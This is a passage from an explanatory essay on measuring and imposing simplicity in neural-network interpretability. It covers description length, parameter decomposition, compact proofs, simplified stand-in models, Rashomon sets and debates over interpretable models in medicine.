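But the answer depends on the code. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder could have six latents for the separate properties or nine for combinations such as "blue square". If every combination is equally common and the sender reports each latent's state separately, the six latents take 5.5 bits and the nine take 4.5, so this code, like sparsity, favours the nine. If the sender and receiver agree in advance that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape, either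 set takes 3.2 bits, and the six are favoured because they make a smaller dictionary.

Feature absorption is a similar case. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent of inputs start with S and 2 per cent are the word "short", sparsity favoured switching off the "starts with S" latent for "short". If the sender reports each latent separately, description length favours the same mistake, because it takes 0.544 bits and the correct arrangement takes 0.610.

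Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging related latents in a tree, so that the sender mentions "short" only if "starts with S" is active. The correct arrangement then takes 0.541 bits, less than half a per cent below the mistaken one. Counting bits removes the reward for absorption only if the researcher chooses the right code, and even then the incentive to avoid absorption may be weak.

A short code could also be impossible to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that zipping a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. What one part of a zip file means can depend on the parts before it. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by also requiring independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each latent separately and then understand several together by adding up their explanations,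 as with "big", "blue" and "ball". They require this because people cannot keep track of all the possible interactions among thousands of latents. Bits therefore don't measure every heuristic, since the limit on interactions has to be imposed separately.

### Dividing up the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, which are the results of its computations, but not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. Two earlier versions, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), both from 2025, were mostly for toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a whole language model. These methods look for components of the weights that meet four conditions:

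- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The condition about removal rules out a trivial solution. Without it, someone could invent a separate component for each training input that produces the right output for that input and nothing else, then add one leftover component to make the total correct. Each input would need only one component, but together the components would be a look-up table that revealed nothing about how the network works. They fail the removal test because removing only some of the unneeded components would spoil the output. The test also rules out pairs of components that cancel each other out, where removing both does no harm but removing one does.

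VPD keeps its components simple by building them from rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece computes one weighted sum of a layer's inputs and adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the layer's outputs. The first layer of the small price network splits into two such pieces. One computes 2*b* − *d* and passes it to *h*₁, and the other passes *d* to *h*₂. In a language model, a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to describe.

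A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each input. Training lowers these estimates but penalises any change in the language model's output when pieces with low estimates are removed. SPD tested random combinations of removals, while VPD also searches for the most damaging ones. VPD adds a penalty for pieces that are needed often, because a rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative.

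### What the pieces explain

The language model had 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD divided its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that were in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. VPD therefore seems to avoid one of the main weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, which is that the parts they find depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

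The short descriptions lost some faithfulness to the original model. Using only the pieces that mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The removal condition was also only partly met. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of removals, the model's predictions shifted by 0.8 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320, on a scale where zero means no change. They argue that requiring complete resistance to such removals would be too strict, because the search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that barely matter, but they think much more resistance is achievable.

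The length of an explanation can depend heavily on the test of faithfulness. In one example, the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 55 per cent after the text "< u , v". Fourteen of its pieces reproduce this prediction when all the others are removed, but fail completely when an adversary can choose which of the others to leave partly in place. For the similar prediction after "< u", a set chosen to withstand an adversary had 162 pieces. The 14 pieces highlight the main pathways but are not the whole mechanism.

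Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their understanding by editing the model. They found a piece of the model that mattered at the start of emoticons, and changed that piece's output so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This result is evidence that they understood what the piece does, though they admit that they deliberately picked a favourable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

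They want a short description of the network's computation, but they minimise a description of the weights it uses, which they call "merely a proxy measure". The two can differ because the network's non-linear steps may combine simple pieces in complicated ways. They chose rank-one pieces and the penalty on frequent use because these worked well enough, and have no reason to think these are the best choices. They write that "we lack a principled, general-purpose measure" of how computationally simple a piece is, so description length, which was supposed to replace a collection of rough proxies for interpretability, still needs rough proxies of its own in practice.

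### Shorter proofs

Another approach measures how much an explanation shortens a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A researcher who understands how the network works should be able to prove this bound with less computation.

Suppose a network receives five whole numbers from 1 to 100 and has to output the largest. The simplest proof of its accuracy is to run it on all ten billion possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A researcher who has worked out that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it could instead check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 10,000 ordered pairs, and whether the network copies each of the 100 numbers correctly.

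The second proof is far shorter, but it has to allow for the worst case in everything she hasn't checked. For example, the other four numbers might all disturb the copying slightly in the same harmful direction. The proof might therefore guarantee only 90 per cent accuracy for a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. A guarantee close to the real accuracy is called tight. Researchers can usually make a proof shorter by accepting a looser guarantee, so they have to judge length and tightness together. A better explanation allows a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation.

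With this approach, every guarantee is true even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but a wrong explanation is hard to hide because it will usually produce a loose guarantee. Gross and colleagues studied one-layer networks that picked the largest of several numbers, and found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. They also found that the tightness of a guarantee could serve as a measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

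The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. No explanation accounts for them, so the proof has to assume they all add up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues also could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to assess explanations, but note that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

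A long proof may therefore reflect small errors as well as a lack of understanding. Proof length measures how much computation is needed to check the proof, so a short proof does not guarantee that people understand the network.

### The cost of structure and the cost of interpretation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* makes the most general case for description length. It applies the two-part formula for minimum description length to explanations of a network, so the total length is

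(complexity of the explanation) + (bits needed to correct it).

The second term measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Because researchers can compute everything a network does, the paper's method is to find the least complex explanation that meets a minimum standard of faithfulness, rather than to minimise the total. The standard applies to each part the explanation describes, as well as to the final output. This rules out empty descriptions such as "this part is a mathematical function", which are true but not detailed enough to reconstruct the part.

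The paper divides complexity into two description lengths. The first, for structure, is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and connections, which a computer can count. The second, for interpretation, is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts a person has. The paper's small classifier of animals and colours illustrates the first. Each number takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16. One version takes 1,824 bits and includes a connection that lets the pathway for colours take input from the pathway for animals. Removing that connection and its eight numbers saves 80 bits, reducing the total to 1,744.

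Under the paper's parsimony criterion, restructuring a network without changing what it does improves the explanation if and only if it saves at least as many bits of structure as it adds in interpretation. If the separated pathways took 100 more bits to interpret, saving 80 bits of structure would not be worthwhile. The paper assumes, plausibly but without measuring it, that separating colours from animals does not make the parts harder to interpret.

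Reducing these description lengths also may not shorten the explanation a person would receive. The paper proves that the two lengths together set an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. If their total falls from 1,900 to 1,800 bits, the shortest explanation may still take 500 bits, as it did before.

### When does compression help people?

Computers can compress structure automatically, so it would be useful to know when compression also makes interpretation easier. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proves that it does, provided that whenever the code for structures gives one network a shorter description than another, people find the first network's parts at least as easy to interpret. This assumption about the code is almost the whole conjecture that simplicity tracks interpretability. The paper recommends codes that favour sparsity, few dimensions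 and hierarchy, because researchers expect such structures to be interpretable. It concedes that the code in its worked example does not meet the condition.

The condition is hard to meet, as two programs from Michaud and colleagues show. Both add up the last five numbers in a list, but only one is readable. The readable program might take slightly fewer bits to encode, since a starting value of 0 takes fewer bits than 483. But that difference would be tiny compared with the difference in how easily people understand the two programs.

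The paper makes another assumption to keep the number of connections manageable. It relies on a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into smaller functions with only a few inputs each. The number of smaller functions grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but it could still be in the billions. A neural network's arithmetic already has this form, since each addition or multiplication takes two inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any breakdown is small enough for a person to read.

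The idea that compression will reveal something people can understand rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that when neural networks generalise to new cases, humans can understand the algorithms they have learned. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses a weaker version, that humans can understand most of a system's important behaviour through explanations of limited complexity.

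The argument for the principle is that a network can only generalise by using regularities in the world, and people's concepts often describe the same regularities. Compression removes redundant detail and keeps the regularities, so what remains should be familiar. The weak point is the claim that the regularities will match people's concepts, which is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The evidence for that hypothesis from networks is mixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of unreliable rules of thumb.

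They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless unless the principle is true. That may be a good reason for researchers to work as if it were true, but it isn't evidence for the principle. The weaker version is also difficult to test. If someone points to the ranking programs that Lee and colleagues could not fully explain, a defender could reply that this behaviour was unimportant, that its explanation exceeded the complexity limit, or that the researchers needed more time. To test the principle, researchers would have to specify the important behaviour and the limit before trying to explain a network.

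The formal results in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* do not depend on the principle. The paper argues that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, researchers will find this out when they fail to compress the network. But no program can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers might fail only because their search was poor.

### Counting bits in the reader's language

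Defenders of description length can reply that these problems come from using the wrong language, and that bits should be counted in the language of the person who will read the explanation. A reader who knows 50,000 concepts needs about 16 bits to pick out one of them if all are equally likely. Specifying "depression" to a doctor then takes about 16 bits, while specifying it to someone who has never heard of it takes those 16 bits plus the definition. This fits the slower responses to new names in the alien experiments, and it would make using familiar words a kind of compression.

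Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's length relative to the background theory the reader already has. They argue elsewhere, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the best explanation also depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour. The number of bits in the best explanation therefore depends on the reader, the level of precision required and how precision is measured.

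This reply is right in principle, but, as with Endress's proposal to start from the mind's own operations, someone would have to run experiments on people to find how much each concept should add to the description length. In Lage and colleagues' study, a new concept slowed people down about as much as six extra lines of rules, which suggests one possible value. The values could be quite different for other tasks.

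Even a perfect measure of description length would leave out running time, which is what makes the perfect chess program impossible to follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and are therefore poor models of people. It points to a newer measure, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Such a measure could account for how much work a reader can do.

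### Defining explanatory simplicity

Simplicity is only one of the qualities that Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for in an explanation. They draw up a list of "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. A good explanation should, for instance, make predictions that could turn out false, account for several observations together and apply to new cases. It should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it would improve

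log(accuracy) − complexity.

This is the minimum description length formula with the signs reversed, so description length plays a part in more than one of the virtues.

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by its parsimony (the number of things it mentions), its conciseness (the number of bits in its description) or its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a complete table of perfect chess moves could count as a single thing and has low Kolmogorov complexity, but writing it out takes an enormous number of bits. Sparse autoencoders usually minimise a form of parsimony, while Ayonrinde and colleagues minimise a form of conciseness.

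Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice of a suitable measure an open problem and urge the field to agree on one. Researchers could then compare explanations from different methods by how accurate they are at each level of simplicity. Currently, two groups can study the same network and reach contradictory explanations that both seem valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one such case, in which both groups analysed how networks perform the same algorithmic task.

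With an agreed measure, we could tell which of two such explanations was simpler, but that might not settle the dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity as a virtue because they regard it as a sign of truth, which is separate from how well people understand an explanation.

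## What is lost when a system is made simpler

A simple explanation can be unfaithful to the system it describes, and replacing the system with a simpler one that matches the explanation can reduce performance. Suppose a booking website sets its prices with the small price network, but tells the owners of flats that it uses the linear equation, in which every bedroom adds 30 dollars. The owners will understand the equation easily, but it will mislead anyone who adds a second bedroom to a flat four kilometres from the centre, because the network's price doesn't rise with that bedroom. The website could make its explanation true by replacing the network with the equation, but if guests really pay what the network predicts, the new prices will be worse.

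### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers often study a network by first reducing its activations to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original. They put the simplified activations back into the network and compared its predictions with those of the original.

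In one task, closing brackets, the researchers trained small Transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be many symbols back. The trained models did this almost perfectly for new arrangements of brackets, but were right only about 75 per cent of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

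An attention head selects positions in a string by comparing lists of numbers that it computes for each position. When the researchers cut these lists to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original for arrangements seen in training. The two agreed considerably less on new arrangements, although the original was still almost perfect. The shorter lists kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but seem to have lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar strings. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

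Another simplification had the opposite fault, making the network seem slightly more capable than it was. An attention head normally spreads its attention over several positions, but the researchers made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified version was faithful to the original except when the nesting was deeper than in training, where it did slightly better.

The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only the characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java. The worst results came from simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, agreement fell to 75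 per cent for Java and to as low as 61 per cent for the new languages. Agreement did not drop in this way on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues note that simplifying a whole circuit at once might make the simplified version diverge more from the original. The problem may arise partly because they chose the dimensions and clusters using familiar data. Including unfamiliar data could help, but nobody can include every input a model will receive. They compare this with early research on the retina, which used images of simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so researchers could not discover what those cells do until they used more natural scenes.

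### Features that are easy to miss

Reducing activations to a few dimensions usually means keeping the directions in which they vary most. This can discard features that cause little variation, even though the network may depend on them just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with 32 yes-or-no inputs to output the value of one input and the parity of four others. It computed both perfectly on inputs it had not seen. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature, the value of the single input, explained over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations, while parity explained only about 5 per cent.

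When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network could still output the single input perfectly, but its accuracy on parity was no better than chance until they kept at least four. A graph of the first two directions shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the single input, and almost no sign that the network computes parity.

Parity accounted for only a small share of the variation, but it mattered no less to the network. The researchers could reverse the network's answer about parity, without affecting its other answer, by changing the activations along the parity direction. This took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy feature.

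The imbalance has at least two causes. One is that the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on parity first narrowed the gap. Another is that a network can compute parity in more ways. For two inputs, it could check for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A network that mixes such methods spreads the information over several directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained parity first and also counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs.

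The imbalance can also distort comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed parity could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Simple features do not always dominate, though. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour more easily. Some training settings also slightly favoured the harder feature.

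Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features they can easily detect and neglect others that matter. Experiments that change activations only partly guard against this, because researchers usually choose what to change from the features they have already found. A better check is to list everything the system does and see whether the known features account for it. In the small network, this would soon show that no known feature explained its answers about parity. Nobody has such a list for a large language model. Sparse autoencoders might also miss features that matter, because their training rewards them most for reconstructing the largest variations, but the experiments did not test this.

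### Explain the model or replace it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions, such as in criminal justice or healthcare, should use models that are interpretable from the start. She warns that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It counts a model as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated to understand. These are different problems, because publishing a secret model with five variables could make it understandable without simplifying it, but publishing a network with a billion parameters would not make it understandable.

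Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds two main reasons behind Rudin's position. Rudin thinks explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful and may not show how the model works as a whole, and she denies that deep networks necessarily predict better than interpretable models. As evidence of unfaithfulness, Grote cites a test in which saliency maps often changed little when researchers replaced a trained network with one that had random parameters, which means those maps can't be showing what the network learned.

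The case against surrogates can also be put as a dilemma. If a surrogate always agrees with the original, one could use the surrogate instead. If it agrees on 95 per cent of 100,000 loan applications, its decision differs from the original's for 5,000 people, and the bank has no explanation to offer them. For the other 95,000, its decision matches the original's, but perhaps for different reasons.

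Philosophers of science answer the demand for complete faithfulness by arguing that a false description can help people understand something. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by imagining molecules that take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model shows why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, which would be harder to see in a more accurate model. Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealisations. This one is safe to use because physicists know which assumptions are false and when that matters, for example when a gas is about to condense.

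The stand-in that puts all its attention on one bracket is a good idealisation. The real network never did this, but pretending that it did makes it clear that the method is to find the most recent open bracket and predict its partner. The stand-in's failure was also informative. At greater depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention and still made a mistake, apparently because it also gave more attention to other brackets. The researchers could see this only by comparing the stand-in with the original.

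The reply therefore holds for researchers who can check where a simplification fails. It is much weaker for a defendant who receives an explanation of a risk score with no indication of the explanation's limits, because an explanation with unknown errors is not an idealisation in the physicists' sense. Rudin is concerned with this kind of case.

### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

If Rudin is right that interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes, replacing a black box costs little. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why this might often be true. They begin with the observation that quite different learning methods perform about equally well on many datasets. For a chosen class of models, they define the Rashomon set as every model *f* for which

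error(*f*) ≤ error(best model in the class) + *θ*,

where *θ* is a small tolerance and the errors are those on the training data. The name comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to the set.

The larger the set of models that are nearly as good as the best, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, and 1 per cent of them are nearly as good as the best. A random sample of 526 models has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these. If only 0.1 per cent are nearly as good, the sample needs 5,156 models to have a similar chance. Semenova and colleagues prove a version of their result by treating the simple models as a random sample of this kind, though they admit that this is artificial.

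A more realistic version replaces the random sample with two conditions. The measure of error has to be smooth, so that similar models have similar errors, and every complex model in the larger class has to have a simple one close to it. If the good models then fill a large enough region, at least one of them must be simple.

The second condition matters a great deal, because the size of the Rashomon set alone does not show whether a simple tree exists. If the class contains all functions of ten switches, and 11 mistakes are allowed over the 1,024 settings, the number of functions within this tolerance is the same whichever function is correct. Parity and "at least nine" therefore have the same Rashomon ratio. For "at least nine", the set includes a decision tree with a single leaf that always answers "no", because only 11 settings have nine or more switches on, whereas every decision tree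 in the set for parity has more than 1,000 leaves.

In the theorems, a "simpler" model is also just one from a smaller class. A list of 500 enormous neural networks would count as a simple class, so the proof does not show that anyone could read the resulting model. The guarantee also depends on how well the models would do on all possible cases, which nobody can measure from a sample. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check, which is whether several standard learning methods do about equally well on a dataset. If they do, the set of good models may be large, and a search for a simple one is more likely to succeed. The search may be slow, since finding the best short rule list or decision tree can be NP-hard.

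*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) suggests why large sets of good models might be common. Chance affects whether a patient returns to hospital or a borrower misses a payment, so a complicated model tends to overfit. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction are good, and may find an even simpler model among the good ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this can happen even if the process behind the data is complex. A simple model may then predict as well as any other because the data are too noisy to support a better one, so its accuracy is not evidence that the process is simple. The argument is weaker for tasks with little noise, such as recognising a cat in a clear photograph.

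When there are many good models, each one is also a less trustworthy account of the world, as with the models that relied on the cathedral or the town hall.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Most evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate comes from tabular data, such as rows of loan applications. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mostly of generalised additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own comparison covers 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy people give up by avoiding them.

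Billa and colleagues do show that the choice among interpretable methods matters. For predicting numbers, the best methods were fairly consistently explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. A team that tried only linear regression could therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. For classification, the ranking of methods was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that aim directly for sparsity also took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

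The researchers judge interpretability by structural proxies such as sparsity and tree size, because they see no objective way to compare different kinds of model. Results like these therefore measure the accuracy of models that researchers call interpretable, not whether people understand them. The simpler models are also sometimes less accurate, as in the case of wine quality.

### Doubts about medicine

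Grote favours interpretable models in medicine but doubts that the simplest ones are good enough. He distinguishes a strong version of the approach, which uses regressions or decision trees, from a moderate one, which combines a deep network with more readable parts. Deep networks produced the breakthroughs in reading medical images, and he thinks a regression or a tree is unlikely to match them. Even a small tree might not be readable for images, since its branches would depend on the brightness of single pixels.

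Grote's main example of the moderate version is a network by Barnett and colleagues that examines mammograms for cancer. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the network learned typical edges from them. For a new image, it highlights the regions it is using and compares them with these typical cases, much as a radiologist might. Radiologists had a 91 per cent chance of rating a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one, and the network's chance was about seven percentage points lower. Grote regards this as close, but points out that nobody knows how the network compares with an unconstrained one, so it is unclear how much performance was lost by making it interpretable. He also questions whether the method would work where doctors do not already know which signs to look for.

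However, high test accuracy can be misleading. Some deep networks that detected Covid-19 in chest x-rays relied on text in the images, their edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A more constrained model might score lower on the test but do better at another hospital.

Some philosophers would give up on explanations and test medical models in clinical trials, as regulators do with drugs. Grote objects that results from one hospital may not hold at another. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. If doctors have to choose, he prefers a model they understand reasonably well to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. He accepts that this preference is partly a value judgement, and that researchers still have to show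 that interpretable models reduce diagnostic errors.

### Should training impose simplicity?

The moderate approach adds readable parts to a deep network. Researchers can also constrain the whole network during training, as they did with the language models that have few connections. In November 2025, John Wentworth argued that such attempts are unlikely to succeed. He accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis, so he expects a constraint to produce readable parts only if it matches the world's existing structure. He thinks a researcher who chooses the constraint before studying that structure is unlikely to match it.

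His first example is the decision tree. Trees can in principle express any rule, and a small one is easy to read. But random forests, which combine many trees, turned out to be roughly as hard to interpret as today's neural networks. Sparsity may be a better guess, since Wentworth agrees that much of the world is sparse in some sense. But a researcher must still choose whether to limit activations or weights, in which parts of the network, and with what penalty. If the result is hard to interpret, the researcher learns that at least one of these choices was wrong, but not which one.

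A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse models replied that crude guesses have already led to some progress. Sparse autoencoders rely on one such guess, and their latents seem closer to recognisable concepts than neurons are. Limiting the connections as well brought the parts closer still to such concepts, because circuits that would have needed many interconnected latents became short enough to describe. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, researchers should be able to add constraints gradually and keep the ones that help.

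Feature absorption supports both sides. It is the kind of error in the details that Wentworth predicts, but researchers used artificial data to trace it to the L1 penalty. Failure can therefore be informative when the correct answer is known, as it is for artificial data but not for a real language model.

Another participant in the dispute proposed judging a constraint by its effect on performance. On this view, a constraint should hurt performance only if it keeps the network from using the structure it would otherwise have found, and a correct constraint might even make training more efficient. The extra computation that weight-sparse models need is then evidence against their constraint. But some of that computation may be due to inefficient code, which the researchers say they made little effort to optimize.

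A third participant trained a model on bacterial DNA, using neurons designed to be readable, and hoped to find a single neuron for a sequence of 22 bases. Instead, each neuron in a group responded to one position in the sequence. The participant learned more from a chart of how similar the activations were, which required fewer assumptions about how the model organised its information. This is only one person's report, but it fits Wentworth's advice to look for the structure before imposing one.

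Counting the connections in circuits cannot settle the dispute, because sparse training directly lowers that count. A fairer experiment would compare weight-sparse models with models under an equally strict but arbitrary constraint, such as a random set of permitted connections. People who had not built the models would study their parts and predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment would use outsiders because the successful prediction about the bracket circuit came from the people who had trained the model.

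The case for gradual constraints would be stronger if outsiders predicted the weight-sparse models better than the arbitrary ones, if separate training runs produced the same parts, and if further constraints improved the predictions without making the models much worse. Wentworth's view would gain support if circuits kept shrinking while the predictions stayed as poor as before, or if every new task needed its own constraint.
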